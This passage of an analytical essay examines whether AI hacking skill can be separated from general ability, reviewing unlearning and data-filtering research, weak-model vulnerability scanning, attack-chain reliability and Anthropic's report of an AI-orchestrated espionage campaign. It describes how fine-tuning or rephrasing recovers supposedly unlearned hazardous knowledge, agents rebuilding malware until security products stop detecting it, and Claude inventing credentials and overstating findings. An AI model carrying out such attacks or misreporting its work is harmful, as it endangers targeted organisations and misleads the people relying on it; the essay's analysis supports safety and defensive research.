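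In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 also proposed sequences itself when given the shape of a known protein with the sequence hidden. According to HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, 123 of these proteins attached to their targets, and 38 of those matched the original sequence at only 30–50% of positions. Those 38 would be difficult to produce by copying the original from memory.

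The models were much worse at the reverse problem of predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence. On a scale from 0 to 1, HeadTopics reports average scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for a newer internal model, against 0.93 for a specialised system. LeCun and his co-authors cited AlphaFold's success at this task as proof that specialised systems do better, and so far they are right about this task. The evidence for their claim is weaker in protein design, where the internal model matched or beat specialised systems on many tests.

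A general model can thus do part of a specialist's job very well and a closely related part badly, which fits the middle view better than the deep one. However, OpenAI has not disclosed how much biology was in the training data, and UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduced that data. The protein results therefore do not show whether the skill came from mathematics and programming, from reading about proteins, or from practice on protein data like that used for GPT-4b micro.

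### Is hacking nearer to programming or to common sense?

The content of the tasks suggests that programming practice would improve hacking, since an attacker reads and writes code and runs commands, and can do most of this without knowing which companies exist. But the experiments give this little support. The one direct test found no benefit, although its flaws make it weak evidence against a link. No study here measured whether common-sense practice improves hacking, or the reverse.

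The GURU results also suggest that subject matter is an unreliable guide to how closely two skills are related. Practice at writing programs did little to improve the prediction of their output, though these seem nearly the same skill. Common sense improved after mathematics practice, which seems much less similar. If that gain came from the model making better use of what it already knew, reinforcement learning on hacking tasks could improve common sense in the same way, without the two skills having much in common.

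I would still expect programming practice to help hacking more than common-sense practice does.

Coding and exploit tasks overlap heavily in content, and a model has to be able to write working code before it can succeed at an exploit even once. But this judgement is based on the tasks themselves, and the training experiments have not yet confirmed it.

All of these experiments also started with models already trained on much of the web, so none could show whether hacking skill can exist without common sense. To find out, researchers have to remove an ability from a model or keep the model from acquiring it.

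## Whether a skill can be removed from a model or kept alone

Some researchers try to keep one skill in a model and discard the rest, while others try to remove one skill from a general model without harming the others. If hacking were separable in the network, engineers should be able to make a model that can only hack, or one that programs well but cannot hack.

### Training on one skill alone

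The simplest way to get a narrow model is to train it only on the narrow task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) built an artificial task that networks fail to learn this way, though the same networks can learn it under other conditions.

The task is to compute the parity of a set of bits (ones and zeros), meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. The network receives 64 bits, of which 16 matter, in four groups of four. In a simple exercise, a switch indicates which group's parity the network must report. In the combined exercise, all four switches are on, and the network must report the parity of all 16 bits. Neither exercise specifies which bits belong to which group.

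Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the simple and combined exercises together. Of these, 27 learned the combined one within two billion examples, typically within the first 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined exercise alone, and none learned it.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, since the last bit reverses the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. The simple exercises let a network find each group of four bits separately, and then it only has to combine the four results. Networks with two layers for this work did learn faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks also learned the combined exercise from the mixed training, so building up the answer in stages can't be the whole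 explanation.

Hacking may be similar, since a model that can't read code would have no successful browser exploits to learn from. However, the broader training that helped in this experiment was practice at the parts of the task, which is much narrower than practice at everything. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text.

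### Cutting a small model out of a large one

Even if broad training is necessary, a developer could still discard the unwanted skills afterwards by pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network, such as neurons (its small computing units). Keeping only one skill would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, but ordinary training does not favor that arrangement. A network that has to represent more features than it has neurons may spread each feature over many of them.

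Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family. Even after they had pruned as much as they could without permanently losing performance on the first family, a little retraining often restored some performance on the second. The two were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random values each network started from.

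The two families had no relevant bits in common, and neither was a step towards the other. Skills can therefore share neurons without either depending on the other, so if removing hacking from a model also damaged other skills, that would not show that hacking requires them.

The entanglement could also be undone. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the first family, with a penalty that pushed the networks to use as few neurons as possible. They could then prune more heavily, and performance on the second family did not recover at any level of pruning.

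They also compared pruning with distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large model's predictions. In the first test, networks had to recognise only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numbers. Pruned networks reached 97% accuracy with fewer neurons and less data than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. In the second test, models had to predict the next piece of text in Python programs. Pruning a general language model with a billion parameters, then briefly retraining it on Python, again took less data than distillation to reach a given accuracy at a given size.

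But after moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least useful for Python. The model apparently had no distinct set of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned models only on Python or even-numbered digits, so the models, though smaller, may not have been limited to those skills.

### Unlearning hazardous knowledge

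Research on removing dangerous skills grew around a test published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The cyber questions cover all the main stages of an attack.

They also developed an unlearning method called CUT, which fine-tunes a model to reduce

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

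CUT bases its forget loss on a comparison of the network's internal activity under two prompts, one describing the model as a novice at a skill such as penetration testing (authorised hacking) and the other describing it as an expert. Training pushes the activity on hazardous text in the novice direction. The retain loss penalises any change in activity on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two losses.

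| Score (%) | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cyber knowledge | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Guessing would score 25%, so CUT removed most of what the test could detect, with a small loss of general knowledge. Older methods were much less selective. One lowered Zephyr's cyber score only to 34.0% and reduced its general score to 41.5%.

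The general average hides damage to subjects close to the target. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory computer security. Part of the problem is that some of the cyber questions test harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) examined a sample of 128 questions and judged 20 harmless, such as one asking which command changes a file's permissions. If Zephyr had kept its usual 42.9% accuracy on that share of the questions and guessed at the rest, it would have scored about 28%. It actually scored 24.9%, which suggests that it lost some ordinary computing knowledge too.

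### How easily the knowledge returns

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers that read the internal activity of the unlearned Yi and Zephyr models picked the right answers barely more often than chance. An automated search for a prompt to extract a hazardous answer succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi model but failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one.

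Later researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on a little of the material they had unlearned. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr answered 26% of the biology questions correctly after a different unlearning method, NPO. Fine-tuning on 60 samples raised this to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had recorded for the original model. Sixty samples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the network. With a more robust version of NPO, the score after fine-tuning was only 36%.

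Other results support the same conclusion. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. None of them prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough training step sizes. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that the methods that looked best before the attack tended to allow the most recovery after it. RMU, another method from Li and colleagues, had reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the targeted questions to near chance, and relearning restored 28 percentage points.

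A model's score on a removed skill can recover because fine-tuning repairs general damage to the model, rather than because it brings back hidden knowledge. One method in the TRIAGE study had damaged Zephyr so badly that its general accuracy was only 26%. Fine-tuning in the relearning attack partly repaired the model, raising its general accuracy to 55%, and the targeted score rose by 17 points along with it.

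A model can even score low without having anything removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) left Zephyr's weights unchanged and redirected its internal activity while it ran. The model's score on the cyber questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its general score fell by less than one point. The cyber drop is similar to CUT's, but the model still had all the knowledge, and switching off the redirection would restore its score.

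Attacks that don't change the weights are useful tests of unlearning because, as *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) points out, they can only reach knowledge the model has kept. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that recovered supposedly unlearned information with adversarial prompts or just by rephrasing the question. In many of these cases, unlearning seems to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so a low score afterwards is poor evidence that one skill can be removed while others are kept.

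### Keeping the knowledge out of training

A model can't recover what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about hazardous biology. They flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. In the strictest version, they dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a second program reviewed some flagged documents and put harmless ones back.

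Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

The effect of filtering was also much more durable. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The team also fine-tuned models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, which teach no hazardous biology and so can only bring back knowledge a model already has. This quickly undid a safeguard that the team had added to an ordinary model after training, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

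The filtered models still did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They lacked the facts but could read and apply them, so a search tool might supply much of what the filter had removed.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering depends on sorting the training text correctly, which is difficult. Shilov and colleagues mention a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. They therefore tried leaving the documents in and controlling where the network stored what it learned from them. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and train as follows:

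1. Text known to be about the subject changes only the reserved part.
2. For text known to be about something else, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Text of uncertain type trains the whole network in the ordinary way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

In the third step, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved part of the network, though some of the subject leaked into the rest. The leakage was smaller in larger networks, but the largest one compared had only 64 million parameters.

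Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million. Training with the method took about 6% more computing power to reach the same level on other subjects.

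In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and removed the Spanish. A language is more than a list of facts, so this result suggests that developers can sometimes remove a whole skill. But this may be an easy case, because the two languages have few words in common and a model can write English stories well without any Spanish.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to existing "mixture of experts" models, in which a router sends each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular sub-networks that a developer can later delete, but it does not change the components that all text passes through. If part of a dangerous skill lies in those shared components, deleting the sub-networks will not remove that part.

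### Facts about pathogens and skill with software

A developer can leave information about a particular virus's mutations out of a model's training data and lose very little else, because few other tasks require it. But exploiting software requires reading code and working out how it will behave, which programmers also have to do. Removing all the text that teaches those skills would make a model much less useful for programming.

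O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of the training documents. Instructions for a particular hacking tool fit that description, but a model can learn to reason about code from almost any software project. Filtering could therefore keep a model from learning about attackers' tools and published tricks while leaving it able to work out some exploits for itself.

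Some evidence suggests that hazardous knowledge is harder to separate from harmless knowledge in cyber than in biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) taught models to treat marked hazardous text differently instead of deleting the knowledge. For biology, ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to preserve the models' other knowledge. For cyber, the training also needed 4,173 cybersecurity documents, because harmless security knowledge is closer to the hazardous material and the model would otherwise refuse too many legitimate questions.

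The unlearning scores give it less support. CUT damaged the nearest harmless subject in each field (virology and computer security) but preserved college-level biology and computer science. *AGT^AO* (2026) also reports that a model can unlearn the cyber questions without losing computer science, on which it scored 50% before and 51% after. A rival method lowered the computer science score to 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model had probably become worse at giving answers at all and may also have forgotten computer science.

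These results would be surprising if cyber skill were inseparable from computing knowledge. But multiple-choice questions mostly test recall and recognition, which should be the easiest part of cyber skill to remove. A better experiment would filter hacking material from the training data, or make the model unlearn it, and then test whether the model can build real exploits and repair real software. None of these studies did that, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. The contrast convincingly describes what the tasks involve, but it has had little direct testing.

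### Laboratories' attempts to hold cyber skill down

The closest thing to that experiment has taken place in commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. It also reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks.

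Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, about the same as Opus 4.6 (73.8%) and below Mythos Preview (83.1%). The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also describes its cyber skill as similar to its predecessor's.

Opus 4.7 became better at programming without becoming noticeably better at hacking, which is mild evidence against the deep view. Anthropic's efforts to reduce its hacking ability may have cancelled a gain that would otherwise have come with the better programming. Or there might have been little gain anyway, since the general improvement was moderate and CyberGym leaves limited room to improve. Anthropic did not say how large the reduction was or how it tried to achieve it. Measuring the effect would require a second Opus 4.7 trained without those efforts.

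Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a more informative case. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" and attributes its cyber skill to general improvement. It matched Claude Mythos 5 on many general tests and beat it on some. It was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities.

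The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 varied from test to test, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 found flaws in open-source software about as well as Mythos 5 but exploited far fewer of them. On the Firefox test, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its rate of full success was about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it stayed close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six.

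This pattern fits the middle view well. General improvement seems to have brought most of the skill needed to find flaws and some of the skill needed to exploit them, but the last steps of a difficult exploit required something more. That could be practice at exploits, though the phrase "not specifically trained" is as loose as Anthropic's earlier one about Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 might also be better at long, difficult tasks in a way that the general tests missed.

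Both Opus models remained capable at cyber tasks, so neither is an example of a model that can program but not hack. At most, Anthropic kept their attack skill from rising as far as it might have.

### Skills that are present but blocked

Much of the difference customers see between models comes from safeguards, which are simpler than removing a skill. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5, which it offered to a small group of defenders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable 5 through the public service could therefore record a poor hacking score without learning what the underlying model can do.

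Anthropic limited Opus 4.7 in both ways. It tried to reduce the model's cyber skill in training, and it added safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests, while letting security professionals apply for access. Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form that programmers write, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic says this is because attackers more often work with compiled programs. The two searches must share a great deal of skill, so it would be very hard to separate them inside the network, but a filter only has to tell the requests apart.

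The difference between blocking a skill and removing it matters if someone steals the model. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without the filter and would have all of Mythos 5's cyber skill. If Anthropic's training really lowered Opus 4.7's skill, a thief would get a model that was worse at cyberattacks, but the unlearning experiments are a reason to check how much of the skill a little fine-tuning would bring back.

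## Whether an attack can be divided among narrow tools

Attackers may not need a single system with every ability, even if engineers cannot remove hacking skill from a general model. A person could choose the target, one program could search it for flaws, another could test them, and a language model could write the code connecting these steps. The attack would then be separable as a task, because no part would require all the abilities needed for the whole. The machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge worked roughly like this, but the contest supplied their targets. How far real attacks can be divided this way depends on which steps weaker systems can do and what it takes to join them.

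### Weaker models and Mythos Preview's best-known flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within two days, the security company AISLE had tested how much of the model's showcased work cheaper models could reproduce. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that the cheaper models reproduced much of it and concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. Fort founded AISLE, which sells such a system.

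The main test used a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found and exploited in the FreeBSD operating system. The code copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size space without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could overwrite neighbouring memory and take over the machine. AISLE isolated the function (a named block of code) that contained the flaw, explained where its input came from, and asked eight models to assess it in one attempt without tools. Most were open models and several were small, but one was a closed Google model and another, DeepSeek R1, had 671 billion parameters. All eight found the flaw, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million units of text.

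Results on other tasks were mixed. One task used the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on numbers wrapping around. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, worked out the whole flaw. Another task used a short Java program that seems to pass a user's input to a database but discards it. Several large commercial models wrongly called the program vulnerable, while some small ones correctly identified it as safe.

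After AISLE published these results, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when given the repaired code. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 trials on the original code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 trials on the repaired code.

| Model | Explained the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the harmless Java program | False alarms on repaired FreeBSD code |
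|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | No | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | Partly | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | No | In 3 of 4 trials | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | No | No | 2 of 3 |

Of the two GPT-OSS models, the larger did better on the OpenBSD flaw and the smaller on the Java program. If this reversal is real, a single underlying ability cannot explain it, so even the skill of reading code for flaws has separable parts. But each result seems to come from one trial, and a model can easily give a different answer the next time.

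AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Mythos Preview's exploit was too long to send in one message, so the model had split it across 15 requests. None of the weaker models proposed this. Some suggested other ways around the limit, but AISLE did not build or run them. Fort suggests that the ability to invent such a method may be what distinguishes a model like Mythos Preview from the rest.

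### Being shown where to look

One objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has millions of lines of code, and AISLE showed the models one function. For the OpenBSD flaw, it also told them to consider wraparound.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this help mattered. Semgrep, which also sells code scanning, gave five models the whole files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts at each file. The models reported the right function as their main finding in only 2 of 40 attempts on the FreeBSD file and 1 of 40 on the OpenBSD file.

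Semgrep then gave the models only the vulnerable function. When given whole files, Claude Opus 4.6 had not led with the right flaw in any of its 16 attempts. Given only the function, it identified much of the flaw in all 16, so choosing the right piece of code made a large difference. Semgrep did not run this test on Mythos Preview, so its results do not show how much better that model would have done with the same simple prompt.

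Fort accepts that AISLE's scores were an upper limit on what the models could do unaided, but replies that software can choose the code for them. To show this, AISLE built a simple scanner, which Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes. It processes every file separately:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it.
2. The model uses the briefing to look for flaws.
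3. The model reviews each suspected flaw sceptically several times, with a tool for searching the rest of the code, and a final review decides whether to keep it.

AISLE ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD kernel code, using OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, GPT-5.4-nano. After ten hours, hundreds of suspected flaws had passed the third step. AISLE ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of AI coding assistants. Several were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one. Model use for the whole project, including other tests, cost under $100.

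This is a good answer to the claim that weak models can find flaws only when someone points them to the right function. But people and other AI tools still had to pick the real flaws out of the scanner's results. Fort also reports no success with the scanner on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in the encryption library OpenSSL. Cheap models that scan every file may find many of the simpler flaws but still miss the difficult ones.

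### What false alarms cost

The 18 correct answers on FreeBSD's original code are weak evidence of skill without the results on the repaired code, because a detector that called every function vulnerable would never miss a flaw.

False alarms matter so much because serious flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain a serious flaw. A detector catches all five but wrongly flags two-thirds of the sound functions, the same rate as AISLE's 12 in 18. Then

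false alarms = 2/3 × 9,995 ≈ 6,660

and only about one alarm in 1,330 is real. If each alarm took 20 minutes to check, one person working full time would need about a year to get through them.

Two-thirds probably overstates the false-alarm rate for ordinary code, since a repaired function looks very much like the flawed one. AISLE's scanner, which has a review stage and uses a partly different set of models, also did much better on this test. It found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and falsely reported it in the repaired code in only 1 of 18. At those rates, the same 10,000 functions would produce three or four real flaws and about 555 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that caught all five flaws could wrongly flag only about one sound function in 2,000.

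An outside test of the scanner found many false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it with two open models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the flaw that Mythos Preview had found. With Google's Gemma 4, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. The author, who sells a course on such methods, read all 30 and found one real defect, which was not the flaw Mythos Preview had found. Gemma missed that flaw because it described a length check that did not exist in the code.

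Gemma found the flaw it had missed in all 17 repeat scans of the file, but false alarms remained a problem. The author therefore added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach, and this cut the 30 findings to five. When given a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, this stage kept it in all five tests.

Repeated checks work best when their errors are independent. A check that kept every real flaw and rejected 95% of false alarms would reduce 6,660 false alarms to about 333, and a second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would reduce those to about 17. But asking the same model again doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. Three of AISLE's six models were wrong about the repaired code in all three trials.

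Telling real flaws from apparent ones is therefore part of the skill of finding them. A harness that tests each suspected flaw can do some of this sorting, but someone has to know which test to build, and not every kind of flaw causes a crash.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Mythos Preview led on the Cyber-ECI mainly because it was better at building exploits. Epoch AI leaves open how much better the model was than earlier ones at finding flaws on the same budget.

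The best-known evidence for doubt comes from curl, a code library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), explains that someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl in May and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false alarms, and the fourth was an ordinary bug, which Epoch AI also counts as a false alarm.

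Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than those tools. He acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview, because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs. But vulnerabilities remained after the scan. In autumn 2026, Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, announced a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including one of high severity. He did not say what had found them, and some may have entered the code after May.

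The gap between models can also reverse for particular kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested for a flaw that lets one user open another user's records by changing an identifier. Mythos, running inside an Anthropic security product, came 15th of 17 in the share of known flaws it found. The exact rank means little, because the product was looking for many kinds of flaw at once and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. The result is still a reason not to treat discovery as one skill.

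Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Its skill at writing exploits may explain part of this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that a flaw isn't real, since exploiting it may be beyond the model's skill. Stenberg's report partly fits Epoch AI's view, because it also described about twenty ordinary bugs with hardly any false alarms among them.

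Defenders can sensibly let cheap models search everywhere, since finding and repairing flaws rarely requires a full exploit. An attacker could use the same models to search and pass the best results to a person or a stronger model. The attacker needs only a few exploitable flaws, so a search that misses most of them can still be enough. But building the exploit then becomes the limiting step, and AISLE's results provide no evidence that weak models can do it.

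### Long chains of steps

A real attack usually takes many steps, and small differences in reliability add up. If an attack has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and any failure ends it, then

chance of success = pⁿ

A system that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 30-step attack 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, which would correspond to about 96% reliability per step if all the steps were equally hard.

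In practice, many failures don't end an attack, because the attacker can try again. But a person or a program has to detect the failure first. If a harness treats a failed step as successful, it will base the rest of the attack on that step. The table gives the chance of completing 30 steps when the system can retry a step once if it detects that the step failed.

| Share of failures noticed | 95% reliable per attempt | 99% reliable per attempt |
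|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 74% |
| Half | 45% | 86% |
| All | 93% | 99.7% |

A system that is 95% reliable and detects every failure does better than one that is 99% reliable and detects only half of its failures. Good checks can therefore make up for a weaker model, which is the best argument for Fort's emphasis on the surrounding system. Checks are easy to build for steps such as logging in, where a server immediately rejects a wrong password, but harder to build for steps such as deciding whether a stolen document is important.

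An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. If each attempt has a 21% chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 91% of the time. Repeated attempts also affect comparisons between published scores. OpenAI counts a simulated network as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 10% of attempts will pass about 81% of the time.

All these calculations treat failures as independent. If a model cannot do one of the steps at all, retrying will not help, and the whole chain fails no matter how well the model does the other 29. Dividing the work helps in this case because a person or another tool can do that step.

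Failed attempts can also alert defenders. Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of its attempts at each step, detects every failure, and can retry without limit, but each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting it caught. It would complete 30 steps about 85% of the time, whereas it would almost always complete them if nobody were watching. A higher risk of detection would lower this further, so success on an undefended range does not reliably predict success against defenders.

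### Three worms

Programs with no general ability have already carried out long attacks. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person directing each step. Three famous worms show that this can require little ability to tell real-world situations apart.

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released one of the first worms in November 1988. On each new machine, it tried several ways in and stopped when one worked. It guessed passwords by scrambling likely words and comparing them with the machine's stored passwords, which were scrambled in the same way. A match meant the guess was right, so the program needed no judgement about people or passwords. One of its exploits worked on one make of computer but only crashed the targeted program on another.

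The worm was much worse at recognising machines it had already infected. It checked for other copies of itself, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the reply, so he made about one copy in seven carry on regardless. That was far too many, and copies piled up until machines slowed to a stop. The worm still spread, but the extra copies made it easy to notice, which ruined Morris's plan for it to spread quietly.

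Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, spread through ordinary Windows computers but sabotaged only industrial equipment with the same arrangement of controllers and motors that drove centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. People had studied the plant in advance and reduced what they knew to a list of technical conditions. The program could identify its target by checking these one by one, so it needed no ability to reason about centrifuges.

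NotPetya had no comparable test. In June 2017, attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments identified the attackers as the Russian military. NotPetya then spread automatically, using stolen passwords and known Windows flaws, and made computers unusable. Nothing in it confined the damage to Ukraine, and it crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and many others. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

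A program that cannot tell one company from another can therefore do enormous harm, at least in attacks that spread indiscriminately. But skilled people designed all three worms and chose the exploits in advance. A worm can only repeat methods its designers expected to work, while an attacker in an unfamiliar network has to decide what to try next. Language models are useful to attackers partly because they can make some of those decisions.

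### The espionage campaign of 2025

The Chinese state-linked campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 combined people, ordinary hacking tools and a general model, Claude. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but that is little evidence of how the necessary abilities were divided, because a person who spends ten minutes choosing the right target may contribute something the model could not have supplied even with much more time.

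Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people and Claude divided the work. People chose the targets. Claude then mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses, but a person decided whether to go on to attack. People also approved using stolen credentials to reach further systems and made the final decision about which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

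The harness also contributed by splitting the attack into small technical tasks, giving them to separate instances of Claude, recording progress and moving the operation from one phase to the next. Most of its tools were standard and freely available, such as network scanners and password crackers. The harness let Claude test exploits by making a successfully exploited machine send back a signal.

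This arrangement suited Claude's weaknesses. Claude invented credentials and overstated its findings, so the attackers had to check its results carefully and gained less from its speed. A harness can detect an invented password by trying it, but detecting that a supposedly secret document is already public is harder, because that requires knowledge of the world outside the network.

The harness may have mattered more than the range of techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used 30 attack techniques, which was more than the median of 16 but no more than several accounts rated low-risk. The paper concludes that the group stood out because its harness let Claude link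 the techniques into a whole operation. The score partly measures how much the model contributed, so it is not an independent test of that conclusion.

Most of the other attackers used models for a narrower part of the work. About 69% of the accounts used them to develop attack tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used them to move between machines inside a network. The accounts are not a random sample, because Guru and colleagues chose those with enough detail to analyse. Still, the pattern suggests that attackers were already dividing operations, with models writing code in advance and people or conventional software doing much of the work inside the network.

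By September 2026, other attackers had adopted the espionage group's approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes state-linked groups, criminals and lone individuals using several AI agents together in attacks. One group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The security products thus provided the automatic check that the attackers needed. People in these operations still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

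These operations show that a model need not supply all the judgement an attack requires. If a person has already chosen a real company and will later check the stolen files, the model can do most of the technical work without having to decide whether the company exists. None of the operations shows that narrow models are enough, because Claude is a general model and used its general knowledge in every task.

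## Models that hack well and fail easy questions

When people, tools and a model share the work of an attack, the people and tools can make up for whatever the model lacks. A model that hacks expertly on its own but lacks an ability almost everyone has would be more direct evidence that hacking does not require that ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 models are good candidates because AISI reported in December 2026 that two of them had beaten its hardest hacking test.

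### A simulated company with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find, and its defences are stronger. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

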